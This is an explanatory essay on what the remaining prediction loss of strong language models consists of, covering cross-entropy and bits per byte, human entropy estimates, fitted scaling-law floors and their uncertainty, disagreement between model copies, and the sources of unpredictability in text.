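# What the Remaining Prediction Loss of Strong Language Models Consists Of

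## Loss, entropy, and two ways to read the question

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the text so far. Tokens are usually words or parts of words. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting the network's parameters to give more probability to the tokens that came next. This stage is called pretraining, and a network with no further training is called a base model. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, and later training shapes the way they respond to users and provides much of their skill at reasoning.

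On text held out of training, even the strongest base models spread their probability over many tokens that do not come next, and the loss is the average penalty for doing so. Researchers can measure the loss to several decimal places, but it is much harder to say what it consists of. Part of it may come from facts and skills that the model lacks, part from habits of particular writers that it has not yet learned, and part from unpredictability that no model could eliminate.

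### Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the example context "The food was". Many words could follow it, such as "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". The penalty for a token is its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Surprisal is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. If a model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.25 and "bland" 0.01, the surprisal is 1.39 nats (exactly 2 bits) when "delicious" comes next and 4.61 nats when "bland" does.

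The loss is the average surprisal over a large sample of text. Write X for the context, Y for the token that follows, and q for the model's probabilities:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log q(Y \mid X)]$$

The technical name for this loss is cross-entropy. In coding theory, cross-entropy is the expected number of bits needed to encode events from one distribution with a code designed for another (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023), so a better predictor is also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in these terms. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

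Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 2 nats per token is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

### Nats per token and bits per byte

A loss in nats per token depends on how long the tokens are. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might treat "unpredictability" as one token or as four, so the same total surprisal would be divided by one or by four. Researchers usually avoid this problem by dividing by the number of bytes used to store the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a large public training corpus, converts the loss to bits per byte by multiplying nats per token by the number of tokens per byte, then dividing by ln 2 to turn nats into bits.

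On that corpus the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces 0.29335 tokens per byte, or one token for every 3.4 bytes. A loss of 2 nats per token is then

$$0.29335 \times \frac{2}{0.6931} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits per byte.}$$

Now suppose a second model predicts the text exactly as well, at 0.85 bits per byte, but uses longer tokens, averaging 0.25 tokens per byte. Its loss is 2.35 nats per token, and its perplexity is 10.5, compared with 7.4 for the first model. Anyone comparing only the perplexities would wrongly conclude that the second model is weaker.

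The distortion can be extreme. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) considers a model tested on a language whose script it has never seen. The tokenizer splits the text into many tiny fragments, and the perplexity falls even though the model has no knowledge of the language. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) starts from models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. Their loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens and 12.2 nats for 200,000.

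Gao and colleagues recommended bits per byte as invariant to the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it is not quite invariant, since untrained models with different vocabularies score differently. On English web text, the untrained score is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. The scores differ because the usual tokenizers turn common strings into single tokens, which makes ordinary text more probable even before the network is trained. Bits per byte still fairly measures how well a tokenizer and a model together predict a text, but it doesn't isolate what the network has learned.

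In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, an uncorrected curve would understate the progress made at that step. The faster decline began well after the tokenizer change.

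### The floor and the excess

Let p stand for the true probabilities, the frequencies with which each token would follow a given context in the whole population of text that the sample comes from. The surprisal of a token under the model equals its surprisal under p plus the logarithm of p/q. Averaging both parts gives an identity that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, put at the base of their analysis:

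$$L(q) = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]$$

The first term, H(Y|X), is the irreducible loss, or the floor. It is the conditional entropy of the next token, which is the average surprisal for a predictor that knew the true probabilities. It does not depend on q, so no change to the model can affect it. The second term, the reducible loss, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

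The floor depends on the context. A reader who can see a book's title page or the previous ten chapters is less uncertain about the next word than someone who can see only one sentence, so the floor for that reader is lower. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given a particular context, and the word need not be random in any deeper sense.

The same loss can be entirely irreducible or entirely reducible. Suppose a text reports the toss of a fair coin, and the model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each. The expected loss is log 2, about 0.69 nats, and all of it is irreducible. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If a model is asked who feared violence and gives the councilmen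 and the demonstrators equal probabilities of one half, its loss is also log 2, but all of it is reducible, because a human reader is certain that it was the councilmen.

The two numbers are not enough to distinguish them. Arora and Goyal conclude more generally that the corpus and the model's loss do not determine the split without outside knowledge of how predictable the text is. Researchers do estimate the floor, mostly by fitting curves to the losses of many models, but such an estimate is an average over a whole corpus and can't be applied to any particular word.

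Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also give a concrete interpretation of the second term, the reducible loss, for calibrated models. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: when it gives a token 70%, the token follows 70% of the time. For such a model, the reducible loss equals the information in the context about the next token that the model's prediction leaves out. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each token at its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated but would use none of that information. In the small character-level models that the researchers trained, correcting the calibration removed less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss, so almost all of that loss was information the models had failed to use.

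### What remains and what goes next

The question of what the loss consists of can be read in two ways, which people easily confuse. It can mean how much of a strong model's remaining loss is ignorance, how much is unlearned style, and how much is the irreducible floor. It can also mean what the model will learn when more parameters, data or training lower the loss a little further. The answers can be entirely different, because the floor can make up most of the remaining loss but cannot account for any reduction in it.

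A biased coin is enough to show it. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability p = 0.7, and the model has a single adjustable number z, called a logit, which sets its probability of heads to q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected loss is

$$L = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and the slope of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). Multiplying them leaves a very simple gradient:

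$$\frac{dL}{dz} = q - p$$

Training moves z against the gradient, so a negative value pushes the probability of heads up.

| Model's probability of heads | Loss (nats) | Floor | Reducible part | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 | +0.2 |

At q = 0.7 the loss is still 0.611 nats, but the average gradient is zero. Each head moves the logit up in proportion to 0.3 and each tail moves it down in proportion to 0.7, but heads come up seven times in ten, so the updates cancel on average. The floor therefore adds noise to training, which can slow it down, but doesn't move the model consistently in either direction.

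The same holds for a real model with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, where the average gradient on each token's logit is again q minus p. More generally, H(Y|X) does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the expected loss equals the gradient of the divergence. However, a model trained repeatedly on the same hundred tosses can memorise them, and its training loss will then drop below the floor while its loss on fresh tosses gets worse. Arora and Goyal note that large models are often trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, which keeps the training loss close to the loss on held-out text.

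A loss made up mostly of unpredictable wording therefore does not imply that training pressure is mostly about wording. Even if 95% of the remaining loss came from the free choice between "big" and "large", all of the average training pressure could still come from dates, proofs and chemical formulas.

Arora and Goyal use this point to explain how a tenfold increase in data can change a model's abilities so much while barely lowering the loss. In the fitted formula they use as an example, going from 100 billion to a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by about 0.16 nats. This drop is small compared with the floor of 1.61, but it nearly halves the part of the excess loss that comes from limited data, from 0.34 to 0.18, and they locate the model's mistakes in that part.

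A comparison of trained models by Schaeffer and Koyejo shows that the largest part of a loss can account for little of the difference in loss between models. They split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer, measured in bits, into three parts: giving one of the listed options at all (format), picking the right one (decision), and spelling it out (rendering). In one set of models that answered MMLU, a broad exam, by option letter, the decision made up 83% of the loss. Yet when they compared models with different tokenizers, the decision accounted for at most about 5% of the difference in loss, because every model was guessing and so needed about the same number of bits for it. The comparison was between tokenizers, not between amounts of training, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

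Even within the reducible loss, stock and gain can differ, because some parts shrink faster than others. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided this loss into a part that disappears when several models of the same size pool their predictions and a part that all of them share. For one family of open models trained on the web corpus C4, their fits imply that making the model ten times larger cuts the shared part by about 42% and the other part by about 31%. They didn't divide the loss by subject matter, and their division depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss. But if the losses from rare facts and from writers' quirks shrink at similarly unequal rates, a list of what a model has yet to learn would be a poor guide to what it will learn next.

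### Candidates for the reducible part

Part of the reducible loss could come from missing knowledge of the world, such as which year follows "the treaty of" or which enzyme a paper will name. It could also come from weak inference, such as failing to work out who "they" are, carry a sum to its last digit, or see which lemma a proof needs. Understanding Winograd's sentence takes both knowledge and inference, since the reader must know that demonstrations can turn violent and apply this to the pronoun.

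The third source of reducible loss is features of authors, which are easy to mistake for noise. Suppose half the writers in a corpus choose "whilst" over "while" nine times in ten, and the other half do the reverse. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart gives each word a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69 nats at every such choice. A model that can infer the writer's group from earlier spellings such as "colour" and "organise" can reduce the loss to 0.33 nats, which is the irreducible part. The difference of 0.37 nats is as reducible as the loss on a date, and it comes entirely from missing information about the writer. The same applies to beliefs and errors. To predict what a flat-earther will write about the horizon, a model needs to represent what flat-earthers think.

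Arora and Goyal's theory leaves out this third candidate. It assumes that a model's excess loss closely tracks its errors on multiple-choice questions about what a text means. They support the assumption with a theorem that suitable questions exist, but the questions in the proof only split the vocabulary into two lists and ask which list contains the next word. Such a question could test the choice between "while" and "whilst" as easily as the choice between "councilmen" and "demonstrators". Neither this theory nor the coin argument settles how the reducible loss divides between world, inference and author, so the division has to be measured.

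The answer matters to people who work on overseeing AI. Pachocki proposes limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until their ability "to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a set milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). What a lower loss means for oversight depends on what the model learned in reaching it. Some proposed oversight methods try to read a model's knowledge from its internal workings without human labels, and they can succeed only if the model represents what is true in addition to what people would say. Late training would help these methods if it mostly improved the model's representation of the world, but they might end up reading human opinion instead if it mostly improved the representation of the writers.

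## How low the loss can go

Nobody can measure the floor directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token. But any predictor's average loss on fresh text is an upper limit on the floor for that kind of text, because the reducible part of a loss is never negative. Researchers first used people as the predictors for estimating this limit.

### People guessing letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people guess passages of English one symbol at a time, where each symbol was one of the 26 letters or a space. They guessed each symbol until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

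The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage. A perfect copy of the subject who had only the list could make the same guesses in the same order and recover every letter. Shannon could therefore estimate the entropy of English from the statistics of the counts, which are much simpler than the statistics of letters. If q_i is the share of symbols that an ideal guesser gets on the i-th guess, the entropy F per symbol satisfies

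$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The bounds differ because a guess count doesn't show how confident the guesser was. Suppose each position has only two possible letters, and the first guess is right 80% of the time. Every position might be an 80/20 choice, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or 60% of the positions might be certain and the other 40% coin tosses. The first guess would still be right 80% of the time, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. These are the upper and lower bounds that the formula gives.

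Shannon took the text from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter when the subject knew the 14 preceding letters, and 0.6 and 1.3 when the subject knew 100. Because the samples were small, the upper bound rises from 1.7 to 2.1 when the subject knows 14 letters instead of 13, although extra context cannot make a letter harder for an ideal guesser. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, and argued from rough calculations that the slack in the bound more than made up for human mistakes. Only the upper end of the often-quoted range for the entropy of English, 0.6 to 1.3, follows from the guesses without that extra argument.

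Thomas Cover and Roger King removed the ambiguity about confidence in 1978, in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, by making their subjects bet. A subject divided their capital among the 27 symbols before each letter, and the stake on the correct symbol paid 27 times its value. If the capital has grown by a factor S after n letters, the entropy under the subject's own probabilities is

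$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S$$

Someone who spreads their capital evenly over the possible characters neither gains nor loses, so the estimate is the full 4.75 bits per character. Twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography, spending about five hours each. The best of them reached 1.29 bits per character, and combining the subjects' bets gave 1.25. Teahan and Cleary (1996) cite 1.25 as an upper bound in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. The information theorist Kontoyiannis reports the result as a range of 1.25 to 1.35.

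### People and models on the same text

Large models have since gone far below these numbers. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile. A character of plain English takes one byte, so both figures are less than half of what Cover and King's gamblers achieved, and below Shannon's lower bound. However, the gamblers predicted one paragraph of a biography, without capitals or punctuation, while the models predicted web pages and other documents, some of which may have been in their training data.

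*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares people and models on the same web text. In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the most likely next token, seeing the correct answer after each one, and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

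Part of this gap comes from the unfamiliar units. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They mention two other possible reasons for the change: people may prefer to guess whole words, and this filter often removes rare proper nouns, whose frequencies models estimate better than people do.

Their second experiment measured human loss instead of accuracy. No one can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so each of 54 participants saw a passage with two candidate continuations, one real and one generated by a small model, GPT-2, and gave the odds between them. Enough comparisons for one passage yield the probability people give to the real token. A player who knows how GPT-2 writes could do well by spotting the fake, so the researchers weighted the payments such that a rational player would earn most by reporting their own odds for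 the text.

People again did worse than fairly small models, such as the larger version of GPT-2. The experiment covered only 120 passages and assumed that all participants assign the same probabilities. Its main known error makes people's results look better than they are, since the method can understate a predictor's loss by up to about half a bit per token. The measured gap between people and the models was much larger than that.

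Language models surpassed people at predicting text years ago, so human performance can't serve as an estimate of the lowest possible loss, even though people wrote the text.

### Reading the floor off a curve

The alternative is to train many models of different sizes and extrapolate from their losses. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, when data was plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters fell in proportion to N^−0.076. Their formulas had no constant term, so the predicted loss approaches zero, which is impossible for text with any unpredictability. They also found that their laws for compute and for data contradict each other beyond a certain scale, at about a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token. They offered this crossing point as a rough guess at the entropy of language, but warned that its position could be off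 by a factor of ten in either direction.

Later that year, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Tom Henighan and colleagues added a constant to the curves they fitted to models of images, video and mathematics. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking power law as the divergence between the data and the model, the two terms that sum to the loss. On this interpretation, models with a billion parameters were almost perfect at predicting photographs reduced to 8 by 8 pixels.

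For language, the best-known constant comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their 2022 paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives the loss in nats per token for N parameters and D training tokens as

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

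The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. DeepMind used the study to choose the size of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, a loss of about 1.94 nats. About 0.25 nats of that, or 13%, is reducible.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a plot in the PDF, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01 nats. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its error bars were also suspiciously narrow. An interval as tight as the one reported for how to scale model size with compute would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than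 500.

There turned out to be two causes. The paper had rounded its constants, and the exponent on data is so sensitive that using 0.28 in place of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The more serious fault was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors where it should have summed them and so stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with its constants slightly shortened, is

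$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For Chinchilla, this gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97, of which 0.16 (8%) is reducible. The table compares the formulas at this point and at one well inside the range of the original runs.

| Constants | Loss, 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | Loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Floor | Reducible part at 70 billion |
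|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 2.39 | 1.94 | 1.69 | 0.25 (13%) |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 2.36 | 1.92 | 1.69 | 0.23 (12%) |
| Refit | 2.37 | 1.97 | 1.82 | 0.16 (8%) |

### Why the constant is so uncertain

Within the range of the data, the refit and the unrounded original differ by less than 0.02 nats, but their floors differ by 0.12. For Chinchilla, both formulas give about the same loss from finite model size, and nearly all of the difference is in the data term. More data could lower the loss by another 0.14 nats under the original, but only 0.08 under the refit. The refit's data term is steeper, so it flattens out sooner and leaves a higher floor.

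None of the runs came close to either floor. The colour scale in the plot started at 2.00 nats, so the best models were at least 0.18 above the refitted value. The standard error of that value is 0.03, which matters because the reducible part of the loss, the gap between the loss and the floor, is also small. If the loss is 1.97, moving the floor from two standard errors above its estimate to two below more than doubles the reducible part, from about 0.10 to 0.22 nats.

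The standard error also assumes that the formula has the right shape. *Skaling* (2026) compared formulas on one large set of training runs. It reports that the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variance, but that its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A competing formula cut the error inside the range by almost half but did only slightly better far outside it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects estimating scaling laws to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the common situation where quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

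If models learn something slowly enough, a fitted curve would count most of the loss from it as part of the constant. Suppose 0.2 nats of the loss came from something that models do learn, but so slowly that each tenfold increase in size removes only 5% of it. Between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, this part would fall by about 0.02 nats, so a curve fitted to those models would assign most of it to the constant, although all of it is reducible. The constant is at best the limit for a particular recipe, with a given architecture and context length. It equals the entropy of the text only if models of that kind could eventually learn everything there is to learn.

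*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered DeepMind's original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance on balancing model size against data still held. But the loss floor is the same however the compute is divided, so it drops out of that calculation, and the guidance can be right even if the estimate of the floor is wrong.

### A floor for recent web text

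The most careful recent estimate comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who needed a floor for the loss in their study of disagreement between models. They tested models on 96 web documents collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Each model could use up to 1,024 tokens of a document, and the first 64 served only as context.

The fit covered five families of models together instead of one, 28 groups of models in all, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Each family had its own power laws for how the reducible loss shrinks, but all five had to share one floor because they were predicting the same text. The best fit put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits. That is about 1.49 nats per token with the tokenizer of one of the families, whose tokens averaged 4.7 bytes on this text. This figure can't be compared directly with the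 estimates of 1.69 and 1.82, which are for a different corpus and tokenizer.

To test how precisely the data determine the floor, the researchers fixed it at other values, refitted the other parameters and kept every value whose squared error was no more than about 26% above the minimum. These values ran from 0.260 to 0.352. The floor cannot be above 0.334, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved that loss on the same documents, so they narrowed the range to 0.260–0.334.

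Subtracting these floors from the losses they measured shows how much of each model's loss is reducible:

| Base model | Loss on recent text (nats per byte) | Reducible share, floor at 0.317 | Reducible share over the range of floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 20% | 16–34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.366 | 13% | 9–29% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.353 | 10% | 5–26% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.340 | 7% | 2–24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.334 | 5% | 0–22% |

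For the strongest model in the table, about 95% of the remaining loss would be irreducible at the central estimate, and at least 78% anywhere in the range. At the upper end of the range, none of its loss would be reducible, but only because the cut-off sets the floor at the best loss so far. A new model with a lower loss would lower that limit. The range covers only uncertainty from the shared curve fit and leaves out, for example, uncertainty from which 96 documents happened to be in the sample, so the researchers treat it as a sensitivity test and not as a confidence interval.

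They used a separate floor for their own small models, which read text one byte at a time with a context of 512 bytes. They extrapolated it from the losses of publicly released models under the same restriction and got 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of any model in this setting, 0.638, so by this estimate about 7% of its loss is reducible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which did best on the recent documents, had a loss of 0.682.

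### The floor moves with context and corpus

Floors of 0.593 bits per byte in one setting and 0.458 in another are consistent, because the context and the text both differed and either can change the floor.

Shannon's bounds both fell sharply between 14 and 100 letters of context. Longer context keeps improving prediction well beyond a sentence, because names, subjects and the author's habits recur throughout a document. Researchers have found that the loss of language models falls roughly as a power law in the length of the context. So a floor fitted to models that read 1,024 tokens is weak evidence of how low the loss could go for a model that reads a whole book.

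The entropy of English also varies with the kind of text. Shannon's subjects generally did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list the losses of five large models on both the recent documents and C4, an older web corpus. All five losses were 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte lower on the recent documents. This difference is larger than GLM-4.5's entire reducible loss under the central estimate. Likewise, we can't use a floor for web pages to predict where the loss curve OpenAI published for its own code will level off.

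Older corpora are also a problem because a model that has memorised part of a text can have a loss below the true floor for such text. An earlier extrapolation gave a floor of 0.437 nats per byte for C4, and the researchers still use it in one comparison. But GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of 0.417 on that corpus. Either the extrapolation was too high or the model had seen some of the documents, and both are plausible because C4 dates from 2019.

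### Disagreement between models

Researchers can show that some loss is reducible without estimating the floor. They train the same model several times from different random starting points, average the logarithms of the copies' probabilities, and rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the copies' average whenever the copies disagree. The difference must have been reducible, and it measures how much they disagree.

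Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled independently trained copies of language models with up to 9.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, pooling three copies lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, so at least 2.4% of the loss was reducible.

The copies belong to Delphi, a publicly released family that also includes smaller models. If the floor is 0.334, disagreement between copies rises from about 9% of the reducible loss at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion, after correcting for the small number of copies. Extrapolating six series of models to a trillion parameters gives shares between 13% and 33%.

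All the copies therefore share most of the reducible loss. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a token is unpredictable, since they may all miss the same pattern. Whether the visible share grows also depends on the floor. If the floor were zero, the share would shrink in all four public model families that the researchers checked, but this reversal happens only at floors of about 0.20 or lower, below the range that their fits allow.

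Disagreement between copies of a model shrinks more slowly on difficult tokens. The researchers sorted the same tokens into six groups by how uncertain a fixed 7-billion-parameter model was about them, then compared copies of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. As the models grew, the copies soon agreed on the easy tokens, and the hard ones made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. Because difficulty was measured by another model's uncertainty, the hard groups contain both tokens that nobody could predict and tokens that these models had yet to learn.

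The researchers also tried to tell those two apart by using a much stronger model as a stand-in for the true probabilities and measuring what best predicts how far a weaker model falls short of it in a given context. At the largest size in each of the four public families, disagreement between copies explained 27% to 54% of the variation, while the weaker model's own uncertainty explained only 10% to 27%. For the small byte-level models, uncertainty explained more than disagreement did. At least for the larger models, a better model often would not do much better on the tokens they are very unsure about.

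### Estimates for single tokens

Badger and Neligeorge try to estimate the entropy of each token separately. Their method starts with an encoder that reads the whole passage, including the text still to be predicted, and compresses it into a short list of numbers. A decoder then predicts each token from these numbers and the preceding text. The numbers are meant to carry much of what is unpredictable about the passage, so that the decoder can mainly model what is predictable.

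The hint has to be paid for. Its size in bits, spread over the tokens of the passage, is added to the decoder's loss:

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{bits in the hint}}{\text{tokens in the passage}} \times \ln 2 + \text{decoder loss}$$

One of their early designs had a decoder loss of 0.3 nats per token, against 2.6 for an ordinary model trained with the same compute, but its hint took another 5.54 nats per token. The later designs use much smaller hints. A hint of 64 eight-bit numbers for a passage of 1,024 tokens takes half a bit per token, or 0.35 nats.

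Badger and Neligeorge report that these models compress text better than ordinary ones trained on the same modest hardware, and that ordinary models generalise better when training pushes the loss on each token towards its estimated entropy and no further, as one would expect if going further means memorising noise. As with any compression method, the total is an upper limit on the average entropy, but the estimates for individual tokens are not guaranteed to be upper limits. They come from models with 75 to 250 million parameters, and a token can look unpredictable simply because a model of that size has learned too little.

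### Telling the model from the source

A reducible loss of 0.16 nats per token is small next to a floor of 1.82. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" (2023), a framework for forecasting AI progress, translates reducible loss into the amount of text an ideal judge would need to distinguish the model from the true source.

Suppose the judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads text that people wrote. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of the true source by p/q, the ratio of its true probability to the model's. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows, on average, by the mean of log(p/q), which is exactly the reducible loss. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 against the model takes about

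$$\frac{\ln 100}{0.16} = \frac{4.61}{0.16} \approx 29 \text{ tokens,}$$

or one longish sentence. With the 0.25 nats that the published Chinchilla formula implies, it would take about 18. Some passages would need many more tokens than the average, and real readers, who don't know the true probabilities, would need more still. The framework includes an adjustment for this.

The same calculation works with the newer estimates. At the central estimate of the floor for recent web text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base could still lower its loss by 0.016 nats per byte, so the judge would need about 280 bytes, or some 50 words, to detect it. At the lowest estimate, 63 bytes would be enough. At the highest, the model would already be perfect, and the judge could not detect it from any amount of text.

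## What makes the next word unpredictable

The floor on prediction loss has very different sources. A novelist's decision about the plot, a typing slip and the result of yesterday's election can each add the same number of bits to a model's loss, but a predictor would need different information to anticipate each one.

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* with text about Vänern, a Swedish lake. A model that can't complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" has epistemic uncertainty because it lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", there is also aleatoric uncertainty, because the text could go on in many ways.

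The division is not firm. A coin toss is random only to someone who doesn't know the coin's exact physical state, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, also consider the two-way split too crude for language and start from the sources of uncertainty instead. Five sources cover most cases of loss on ordinary text.

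| Source | Example | What would make it easier to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's choice of what to say | "Vänern is", then its area, its fish or its ferries | The writer's plan, interests or earlier work |
| The choice of wording | "killed at least 12" or "took at least 12 lives" | The writer's habits or the publisher's style rules |
| Slips and typos | "teh" for "the" | Very little, apart from the writer's usual slips |
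| Facts missing from both the context and the training data | The winner of yesterday's local election | A document that reports the fact |
| Text that has only one possible continuation, but a costly one | The prime factors of a very large number | More computation |

The distinction between the first two rows comes from research on how people produce language. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) note in *What Comes Next?* that a speaker in any situation could have several goals and could express each in several ways. In four writing tasks, they measured how much people's responses to the same input vary in vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

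Slips such as typos are hard to predict, but they add little to the average loss because they are rare. Suppose that one word in 200 contains a typo, and that 50 different typos are equally likely when there is one. A predictor that used these rates would have a loss of about 13 bits on each typo, but typos would add only about 0.07 bits per word to the average. That figure includes the small loss on correct words that comes from leaving some probability for a typo.

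Some errors, however, are systematic. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that training rewards a model for predicting which errors people will make, which is harder than making errors of the same kind. A commenter on the essay notes that a predictor can often anticipate systematic errors by reproducing the process behind them, while random errors are as hard to predict as lottery numbers. If a writer always spells "definitely" with an "a", a good predictor will assign that spelling a high probability after seeing it once or twice.

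### Context, training data and computing power

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the floor to missing context, which is information that is relevant to the output but not in the input. Some of this context is resolvable, because it exists and someone could supply it. Majumdar's examples include a codebase, facts in a database and a user's style preferences. The rest is unresolvable, because the right output depends on taste or on the reader and has no fixed value.

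The resolvable part includes facts about both the world and people, so the distinction between reducible and irreducible loss is not the same as the distinction between the world and the author. A model with only older text can't predict the result of yesterday's election, which is a fact about the world, but it can often predict an author's preference for "whilst".

Majumdar's unresolvable part is also different when the task is prediction. A story may have no single best ending, but the loss depends on the particular ending its writer chose, which the writer's notes might reveal. Taste is therefore part of the lowest loss a model can reach when it sees only the preceding page, and a smaller part when it also sees the notes.

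The lowest loss a model can reach also depends on its training data. The formula for the floor, H(Y|X), describes a predictor that knows the true probabilities of the text. If every article written after an election names the same winner, the entropy of that name is zero, so a model's entire loss on it counts as reducible. But no amount of training on text from before the election will remove this loss. The practical limit for a model that must learn from a given corpus D is H(Y|X,D), the uncertainty that remains given both the context and the corpus.

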